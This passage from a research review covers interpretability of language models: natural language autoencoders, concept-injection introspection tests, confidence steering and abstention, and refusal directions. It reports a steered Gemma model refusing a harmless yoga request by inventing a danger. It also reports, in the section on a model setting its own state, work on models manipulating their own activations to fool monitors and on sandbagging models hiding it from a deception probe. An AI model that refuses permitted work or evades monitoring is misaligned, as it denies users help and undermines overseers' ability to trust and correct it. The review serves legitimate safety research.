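Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. They extend this argument to the steering results. In one experiment, a hidden prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards one kind of output, would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment does show that the edited content can affect the model's choice, which a probe's accuracy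 alone would not show.

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns from the explanations. Judges ranked a true account of a conversation against false ones that differed in a claim or two. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. A language model scored 12% when it read explanations of a Qwen model's activations and about 25% when it read those for a Gemma model. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The explanations were much better at showing which of several different conversations an activation came from.

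Nobody needs an NLA to find out what a conversation says, so Denamganaï added a question that the transcript can't settle, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that better training did little to improve answers to questions about hints, and suggested that the activations may not hold the information. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that, at least for the two models it was trained on.

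Results are better for other kinds of hidden knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. Under nearly all of 32 wordings, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Rewarding true claims made the descriptions more accurate when done in a short final stage of training, but vague when done throughout. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same text produced three different answers in three fine-tuned versions of one model, so an NLA doesn't just rewrite the input text.

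### Asking about an injected concept

Asking the model is the easiest method, but its training data includes a great deal of human introspection, so it can produce a convincing report that isn't based on its internal state. Lindsey addressed this by inserting a known state and checking the model's report against it. For example, he recorded the activation just before a model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words, which gave a direction for "bread". He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the direction to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

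A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often raised false alarms.

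The model detected concepts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through the network. With later layers, it sometimes detected the concept only after mentioning it. In one reply, it denied any injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually didn't report weaker injections, and stronger ones dominated its replies, so that with "dust" it wrote that it saw a speck of dust. With random vectors, the model reported nothing until they were as large as a concept injected at strength 8, and then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

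An injection might just make a model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey tried the same injections with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used stricter controls on two large open models. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had been injected as to say that it had been. Even at a layer where these two rates differed, Qwen3-235B claimed 29% of the time, at one injection strength, to feel as though it had hands. It reported an injection more often than that, so there does seem to be some real detection, but part of the raw rate comes from a bias towards yes.

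The models were also poor at naming what they had detected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to it. Correct naming also dropped sharply when Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the reply began. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and that it produces the right word mostly because steering makes that word more likely.

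How well a model can report its internal states depends heavily on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model family, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This training also seems to teach models to deny having inner states. Ablating the refusal direction in Gemma raised the detection rate about sixfold, but also caused some false alarms.

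| Source | Model | Reports an injection | Also names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
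| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal ablated | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

A model can answer no when asked whether there was an injection, even when its middle layers contain information about it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes such information appearing in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and fading before the output. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same in their models. On trials where the model answered no, the odds of a yes, read from the middle layers, were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

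### Asking for a number

Injected concepts are artificial, but most people who question a model want to know about a state that arose by itself. Martorell and Bianchi studied such states with the four probes described above. Each of their eight models held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't influence later turns. They read the probe both over the reply before the question and at the start of the model's answer.

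The reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the reading taken after it explained 13.6%. Both figures are inflated because they cover only the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relation. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell.

One problem with asking the model is that the question changes its state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe score after the rating question with the score at the same position after the user's real next message, and found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved the score just as far, so the change doesn't come from asking about feelings. The score at the start of one reply had a median correlation of 0.50 with the score at the start of the next. The score at the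 start of the answer to the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the start of that same next reply. The rating therefore mostly describes a state that the question helped to create. It may not describe even that state very well, because the probe score after the rating question comes from the same activation that produces the rating digit and could partly be a reading of the digit.

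The ratings do carry some information about the state, since steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, and chance would give about 8. A finer comparison showed that ratings were slightly more closely related to the right probe. Among models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, asking disturbed the state slightly less in larger models, but their ratings did not match the right probe or the state before the question any better. It is still unknown how the largest models would do. A rating can be useful for prediction even if it does not measure the state, but separate tests are needed to show whether stated confidence predicts abstention and whether self-described risk-taking predicts choices.

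### Can a model set its own state?

If a model could control its own activations, it could control what a probe reads. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested this by adapting a neuroscience method in which people watch a live signal from their own brain and learn to change it. They chose an axis in activation space and showed a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral conduct, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's own activation fell along that axis. The model then had to label a new sentence or push its activations towards one label.

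Li, Xiong and colleagues found that a language model could, to some extent, both report and control its own activations. It did best on an axis that separated moral from immoral sentences, and next best on axes along which activations vary a lot. Its labels were much less accurate than an ideal observer's would have been from the same activations, so the model can't report much of what a probe can read. Control was strongest when the model could write its own sentence, because it could produce the right activations by writing a suitable one. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers fixed the sentence in advance. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose its own words, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range on the morality axis. The researchers warn that a model might fool a monitor in this way.

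Lindsey's aquarium test uses an instruction without examples. A 2026 replication found the same effect in all 14 open models tested, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The word was more present in the activations when the models were told to think about it than when they were told not to. The effect showed no clear trend with model size. A model with 0.3 billion parameters is unlikely to be supervising its own thoughts, so a simpler explanation is that the instruction marks some tokens as worth attending to.

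The same work tested whether models could evade a deception probe. Two Qwen models deliberately did badly on certain questions and hid it, and instructions to suppress the signal did not make the probe any worse at catching them. This doesn't refute the earlier study's warning, because that study's models had seen many labelled examples of the axis in question. Instructions alone seem not to be enough to evade the probe, at least in these models, but a model that gets feedback from the probe might do better.

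### Choosing a reading

A probe is usually the best instrument for a state that researchers can name in advance. It requires only one weighted sum per token, so it can run on everything a model writes. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. An NLA is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. In one of their tests, an automated auditor equipped with an NLA worked out why a deliberately corrupted model misbehaved, without seeing any of that model's training data. A guess from an NLA then needs to be tested by another method, such as steering or searching the training data.

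Outsiders studying a closed model have no access to its activations, so they can only ask the model about its internal state. However, the question lets the model reason again about the whole conversation, and it may realise only then that a task was risky. Asking also relies on the model being honest. For a study of caution, it is safer to treat the answer as another piece of behaviour and to read any activations before asking.

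Adding s times a unit direction to a model's activations raises their value along that direction by exactly s, whatever the direction stands for. A probe that uses the same direction at the same layer will therefore always show an increase, even if the model's confidence, for example, hasn't changed. To test for a real change, researchers need a probe built from different examples, preferably at a later layer, and must also check whether the model's answers change.

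## Does turning confidence up or down change whether a model answers?

Turning confidence down can make a model abstain much more often. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction built to represent confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. It is harder to tell whether the steering changed how confident the model was or just how ready it was to abstain. Only the third of the study's four phases used steering, but the other three help in interpreting it.

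### Offering the model a way out

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. For example, one question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A smaller Gemma model supplied three wrong options for each question. In Phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 such questions with no option to abstain, so that option can't have influenced the measure of confidence. The researchers measured confidence as the probability each model gave to its chosen option, after temperature scaling on a separate 1,000 questions.

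Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered only 43.4% of the questions, and its accuracy on those rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

To find out what governed the choice, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

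probability of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × Phase 1 confidence + b₂ × ease of the question),

where σ is the same squashing function that turns a probe's total into a probability. Ease is the share of 20 runs, with the options reshuffled, in which GPT-4o got the question right. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of ease, of the question's topic and wording, or of how readily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. It still left much unexplained. The regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

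The regression also gives an *implicit threshold*, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. This is where the sum inside σ is zero. For Gemma, b₀ was 2.692, b₁ was −5.575 and b₂ was −0.837. At the average ease of 0.66, the threshold is (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66)/5.575, or 38%. The threshold was 74% for DeepSeek and 67.5% for Qwen. The paper gives 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients of its regression on confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) put the threshold at 56%. Ease had too little effect to explain the difference. The prompt urged caution, and a more relaxed one would probably have lowered all these thresholds.

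### Steering confidence in Gemma

For Phase 3, the researchers needed examples of high and low confidence. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the Phase 2 format and calculated a margin for each:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining.

They picked 25 of the 75 questions with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest, so that the option numbers 1 to 4 were about equally common in both groups. They used only questions the model answered correctly, so the groups didn't differ in whether the model was right. The direction is the difference between the two groups' means at the last token of the prompt.

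They scaled this vector to 3% of the typical activation length at each layer, then multiplied it by a strength from 0.5 to 2, making the push 1.5% to 6% of that length. They reversed the vector to push towards low confidence. They tested both directions on 500 questions not used to build the vector, steering one layer at a time. The effect peaked at layer 31, and the steered results below are averages over layers 30 to 40. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions.

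When steered most strongly towards low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 20 right and 14 wrong answers at low confidence, compared with 50 right and 43 wrong at high confidence.

| Setting | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
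|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 59.2% |
| No steering (Phase 2, all 1,000 questions) | 27.2 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 57.1% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 53.7% |

(The paper also gives an accuracy of 60.5% for the unsteered model, which would require the shares of abstentions and wrong answers to change places. The abstention rate on the 500 steering questions fits the order in the table better.)

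From the bottom row to the top, Gemma's right answers fall by 30.1 and its wrong answers by 29.4. Dropping the same number of answers at random would have left 18.0 right and 15.5 wrong, so steering did only slightly better than chance at selecting which answers to withhold. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the two extremes score almost the same. Steering strongly affected how often Gemma abstains but had little effect on which questions it abstains from, as one would expect from adding the same vector to every question.

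### Setting the threshold by instruction

Phase 4 set the threshold in the prompt, without changing the activations. The model had to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right, then answer if the estimate was above the threshold and abstain if it was below. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. All four models abstained more often as it rose, and Phase 1 confidence still helped predict abstention. In GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression on the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

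None of the models followed the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should switch from answering to abstaining when the instructed threshold passes 80%. For GPT-4o, the fitted switching point was 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, or about 46% at a confidence of 80%. GPT-4o therefore abstained about half the time at that point, even though its confidence was more than 30 points above the instructed threshold. The factor of 1.80 is the weight GPT-4o gave its own confidence relative to the instruction.

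| Model | Implicit threshold in Phase 2 | Weight on own confidence in Phase 4 | Switching point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% (or 56%) | 1.80 | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 67.5% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |
| Exact obedience | – | 1.00 | 80% |

The prompt that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of it and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so the results in Gemma's row come from an unusually effective prompt.

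Phase 4 also showed that when GPT-4o had the option to abstain, its measured confidence in its best answer already reflected the instructed threshold. Given that confidence, the threshold barely helped predict whether the model would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues call such confidence post-decisional and used the Phase 1 measure for their predictions. However, they derived the steering vector from prompts that included the abstention option.

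### Did steering change confidence, or readiness to abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate two routes by which steering could have worked. It might move probability from the abstention option to the answers, or it might change how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. They used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The measure for the first route was

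confidence shift = change in the probability of the best answer − change in the probability of abstaining.

For the second route, they fitted two curves that predict abstention from the probability of the best answer, one without steering and one with it. The gap between the curves at a given trial's observed probability measures how much steering changed the decision rule.

Each unit of steering strength towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. About 0.55 of this (67.1%) went through the confidence shift and 0.22 (26.2%) through the changed rule. The effect that remained after accounting for both routes was 0.32, or 39% of the total. These shares add up to more than 100% because the parts needn't sum to the whole in a logistic model, as the paper acknowledges, so the percentages show only the relative size of the two routes.

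The causal interpretation assumes that the steps happen in the stated order and that no unmeasured factor distorts the estimates. Comparing each question with its own unsteered result removes the effect of stable differences between questions, and controlling for difficulty left the first figure at 71.0%. The researchers also set the steering strength themselves, so the questions can't have influenced it. But they didn't set the confidence shift, and if steering also made the model generally more willing to commit to an answer, that could have changed both the probabilities and the decision.

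A more basic problem is that the confidence shift is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer, which is when the margin was negative. Because the confidence shift is the change in that margin, most of the effect was almost bound to go through it.

The measure is a poor guide to confidence in the answers. Without steering, the average probabilities were 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. Suppose steering only made abstaining less likely, lowering its probability to 0.10. The four answers would share the freed 0.15 in proportion to their original probabilities, and the best one would rise to 0.37 × 0.90/0.75, or 0.44. The analysis would record a confidence shift of 0.22, although the model's preferences among the answers were unchanged. Rescaling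 the four answer probabilities to add up to one would remove this artefact. Kumaran and colleagues rescale this way when they compare Phases 1 and 2, but their mediation analysis uses the probabilities of all five options.

The same doubt applies to the vector. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The average margins were therefore 0.52 and 0.02. Of the 0.50 difference between them, 0.35 came from confidence in the answer and 0.15, or 30%, came directly from the probability of abstaining. Some of the other 70% may also have come from abstention, if confidence in this format is post-decisional. However, all 50 examples ended in an answer, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answering with abstaining. The researchers used Phase 2 activations because a steering vector usually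 works best in the setting it came from.

Their own probes add to the doubt. Gemma's activations in Phase 1, just before it answered, predicted whether it would abstain in Phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after controlling for the probability of the answer and the model's stated confidence. Something in those activations inclines Gemma towards abstaining, and neither measure of confidence captures it. The paper doesn't identify what it is. It doesn't seem to be extra knowledge of whether the answer is right, because the part of a correctness probe's signal that the two measures missed predicted abstention no better than chance.

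### What stated confidence adds

The stated confidence came from a separate step after Phase 1. The model saw the question and its own answer again and chose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the calibrated probabilities. Yet in every model they improved the prediction of abstention over the probabilities alone. The labels and probabilities correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43.

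Other work also finds that models' confidence is less accurate when they put it into words. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, worded hedges, and finally stated numbers.

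Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will give its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". On average, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for this choice than for correctness. For answer probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

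Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of being right, because the model might abstain whenever that estimate fell below some cutoff. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything it shared with the answer probabilities. In the four models that don't reason at length before answering, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely reflects a readiness to commit to an answer.

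Gemma 4 31B's readiness to commit seems to be set before it is asked to choose. A probe on activations recorded straight after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.01), so a vector that increases this readiness could leave the model's signal for correctness almost unchanged.

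This follow-up partly answers the objection to the original steering experiment. Kumaran built two new vectors from activations that preceded any mention of abstaining, so the probability of an abstention option can't have affected either one. One vector contrasted high and low stated confidence, and the other contrasted high and low answer probability. He then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. In Gemma 4, steering with either remainder still changed how often the model abstained. Pushing the stated-confidence remainder down clearly raised abstention, but pushing it up had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions before steering.

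The effect of the answer-probability remainder is the better evidence that confidence in the answer itself influences abstention. It isn't conclusive, because this vector may still overlap with the direction that encodes the upcoming choice. A stricter test would remove that direction too and steer with what is left. In Gemma 3, the model used in the original experiment, the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.80 near the most effective layers, and Kumaran didn't try to separate them. The original result is therefore best described as steering a readiness to commit, which confidence contributes to. Whether this readiness also governs refusal of harmful requests is a separate question.

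### Making a model sound as unsure as it is

A model can also answer and hedge. In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish *uncertainty*, which is how spread out a model's possible outputs are, from *confidence*, which is its belief that a given answer is right. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a third quantity, *verbal uncertainty*, which is how much doubt the wording conveys. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

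To measure it, they had another language model score how decisive each answer sounded. They measured the answering model's actual uncertainty with *semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

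The two quantities often diverge. In Llama 3.1 8B, their correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on a second and 0.05 on a third. Some of the mismatch comes from the entropy measure. When asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the model gave ten versions of "I don't have information about that", so its entropy was zero even though it didn't know the answer. Liang and colleagues describe another failure, in which all of a model's sampled answers to a mathematics problem gave the same wrong result. Ji and colleagues wanted to correct cases where the model's answers vary from one sample to the next but each one sounds sure, which is the opposite of the pudding example.

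They found a direction for verbal uncertainty by difference in means, using the last token of questions that had drawn very hedged or very assertive answers. Adding the direction produced more hedging, and subtracting it produced less. A direction from one set of questions also worked on the other two. To reduce hallucinations, they steered only answers that a detector had flagged as probably wrong, with

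strength = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

where semantic uncertainty is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the strength can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum. An answer that already sounds as doubtful as it should gets no push. The table shows the averages over the three sets of questions, in percent, before and after steering.

| Model | Wrong | Wrong and sounding sure | Right | Abstained |
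|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 25.7 | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 35.4 | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 43.1 | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 27.0 | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms, entirely because the models abstained and hedged more. They didn't learn any new answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, of which 6.7 were wrong answers the model no longer gave and 3.4 were wrong answers it still gave but now hedged.

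The trade-off is much better than in the Gemma experiment. Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.1 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 6.7 wrong ones, and Mistral lost 1.9 to avoid 11.5. One task was multiple choice and the other free text, but the more likely reason for the improvement is that Ji and colleagues decided for each question whether to steer and how strongly. They used semantic entropy and the detector to identify doubtful answers, and the steering direction only made the model express that doubt in words. Training a model to abstain is another way to teach it which questions not to answer.

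In a control test on flagged answers in Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors of the same strength also reduced confident errors.

| Questions | Before | Random vector | Verbal-uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, adding a random vector achieved about three quarters of the reduction that the direction did, and on the other two sets between a third and two fifths. If most flagged answers are wrong, almost any disturbance will replace some of them with something less bad. The direction clearly had an additional effect on two of the three sets, where it also made wrong answers sound more doubtful, while random vectors barely changed how doubtful they sounded.

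Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict both kinds of uncertainty from the last token of the question, before the model generated any text. When these predictions replaced the measured values, confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 28.5% on NQ-Open and 29.7% on PopQA, a smaller improvement than with sampling. On TriviaQA they fell only from 23.3% to 22.3%, a smaller drop than random vectors produced with the sampled values.

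## Is there one internal variable for refusing?

A language model may decline a request because it is harmful, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because the question is unclear. These cases seem to share part of their internal representation. Adding a direction for one case usually makes a model decline more requests of every kind, including ordinary ones. Ablating a direction is more selective, and different directions lead the model to give different reasons. Declining seems to have a common control, but no single variable accounts for all of it.

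### One direction for safety refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions and called it the *refusal direction*. They tested the model on 100 other harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones. The models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

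One direction was enough to turn safety refusal on, and removing that direction stopped most safety refusals. But the direction may partly represent harm rather than just refusal, because it comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The yoga reply supports this reading, since the model invented a danger instead of just declining. Other directions might also work, because Arditi and colleagues compared many candidates in each model and kept the most effective one. Every prompt that called for a refusal was harmful, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model declines for another reason.

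### Eleven directions with similar effects

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven kinds of prompt that a model might decline. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two ask for something the model can't do or treat it as a human with a body. Two are too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and the last consists of harmless requests that sound harmful.

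A direction was computed for each kind of refused request from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for unclear or unsupported requests.

They then added each direction while the model answered the same 200 prompts. The model should decline half of these, and the other half were ordinary prompts. The researchers had chosen them so that the unsteered model declined exactly half of each group. The table shows five of the eleven directions. Each cell gives the percentage declined among prompts the model should decline, followed by the percentage declined among ordinary prompts.

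| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Help with crimes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Unsupported request | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Indeterminate request | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Incomplete request | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Most of the directions made the models decline nearly everything. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, with a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen at the strength used. For all eleven directions, the models handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts correctly. As with confidence, adding a fixed vector changed how often the models declined but not how well they chose what to decline. Differences between directions are also hard to see when decline rates are close to 100%.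 At lower strengths, the directions for unclear and unsupported requests took effect a little more gradually than the safety directions.

Simple geometry may explain much of the similarity. Suppose the direction for safety refusal is (1, 0) and the direction for some other kind of declining is (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine is 0.5. Adding 4 along the other direction also raises the value along the safety direction by 2. Adding enough of either direction could therefore cause a safety refusal. Ablating the safety direction, however, turns (0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87), which keeps 87% of its length. So we would expect different directions to have similar effects when added but not when ablated.

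Joad and colleagues found that ablating a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals and over-refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests. Ablating a direction computed from all eleven kinds of refusal reduced refusals much more broadly, which suggests that they share a component. However, on a pooled set of prompts that the models had declined, ablating the main safety direction changed only 2% to 14% of the outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals.

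The steered models also declined in different ways. With the direction for incomplete requests, they briefly expressed confusion. With the direction for humanising requests, they pointed out that they weren't human, and with some of the safety directions they gave moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The classifier that scored the replies counted all of these as refusals. "One control" therefore fairly describes how many requests the models declined, but not what they said.

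Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared part. A small core of features was active for all kinds of declining, and a larger set was active for only one or a few kinds. The core included features for harmful requests and prohibited content. Some of these responded to harm in one dataset and to the model's lack of an ability in another. Adding the average of ten refusal features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while adding randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

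*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) provides further evidence that ablation is selective. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Ablating either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

### How many directions does refusal need?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably control it, meaning that adding them produces the behaviour and ablating them suppresses it. Each extra direction should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent.

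One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models. Different ways of computing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, which confirms that the 2024 refusal direction was not the only possible one.

Ablating even five directions wasn't enough to remove what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts. They computed these directions from harmless questions, each paired once with a refusing answer and once with a compliant one. In the main test, the model received harmless questions along with an instruction to refuse every request, and ablation was supposed to make it answer anyway. Llama mostly kept refusing. Ablation changed Qwen's behaviour but made many of its replies incoherent.

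This seems to contradict Joad and colleagues, who found that almost any refusal-related direction controls refusal in the same way. The table shows how much the two experiments differ.

| | Joad and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals unrelated to safety | Unclear, unsupported or humanising requests | Harmless questions with an order to refuse |
| Source of the directions | Activations just before the reply | Activations at the end of a written reply |
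| Adding directions | One is usually enough | In Llama, little gain beyond three |
| Ablating a safety direction | Leaves much of the other declining | Leaves most of the refusing on instruction |

In both studies, ablating a safety direction doesn't remove every other kind of refusal. The "one control" result comes from adding directions, while the failure with five directions comes mostly from ablating them.

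The word "general" also suggests more than Wang and colleagues tested. To pass their test, an ablated model has to disobey an explicit instruction to refuse everything. A model may follow that instruction in much the same way as it follows one to answer in French, without using any mechanism specific to refusing. In that case, ablating any number of refusal directions should fail. The five directions also came from standard statistical procedures, and five better-chosen ones might have worked. The remaining conflict is that one added direction was usually enough in one study, while Llama benefited from up to three in the other.

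### Not knowing and not being willing

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusing for lack of knowledge with refusing for safety. They wrote *matched quadruples*, sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, one asks for something it shouldn't provide, and the other two are controls, one for each, that the model should answer. For example, a set could ask how to find the phone numbers of an invented person, a real private individual, and two organisations that publish theirs.

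Son and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and in a version fine-tuned to decline both for missing knowledge and for safety. They kept only the 213 quadruples on which all six models declined and answered as intended. They computed one direction for each kind of declining by averaging the differences between the declined prompts and their controls.

At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, and slightly lower in the fine-tuned version of each model. This overlap is high, but it is the maximum across layers. Both controls also replace a troublesome target with an innocuous one, so part of the overlap could come from this edit rather than from refusing. The pattern did recur in two newer models and on prompts adapted from another benchmark.

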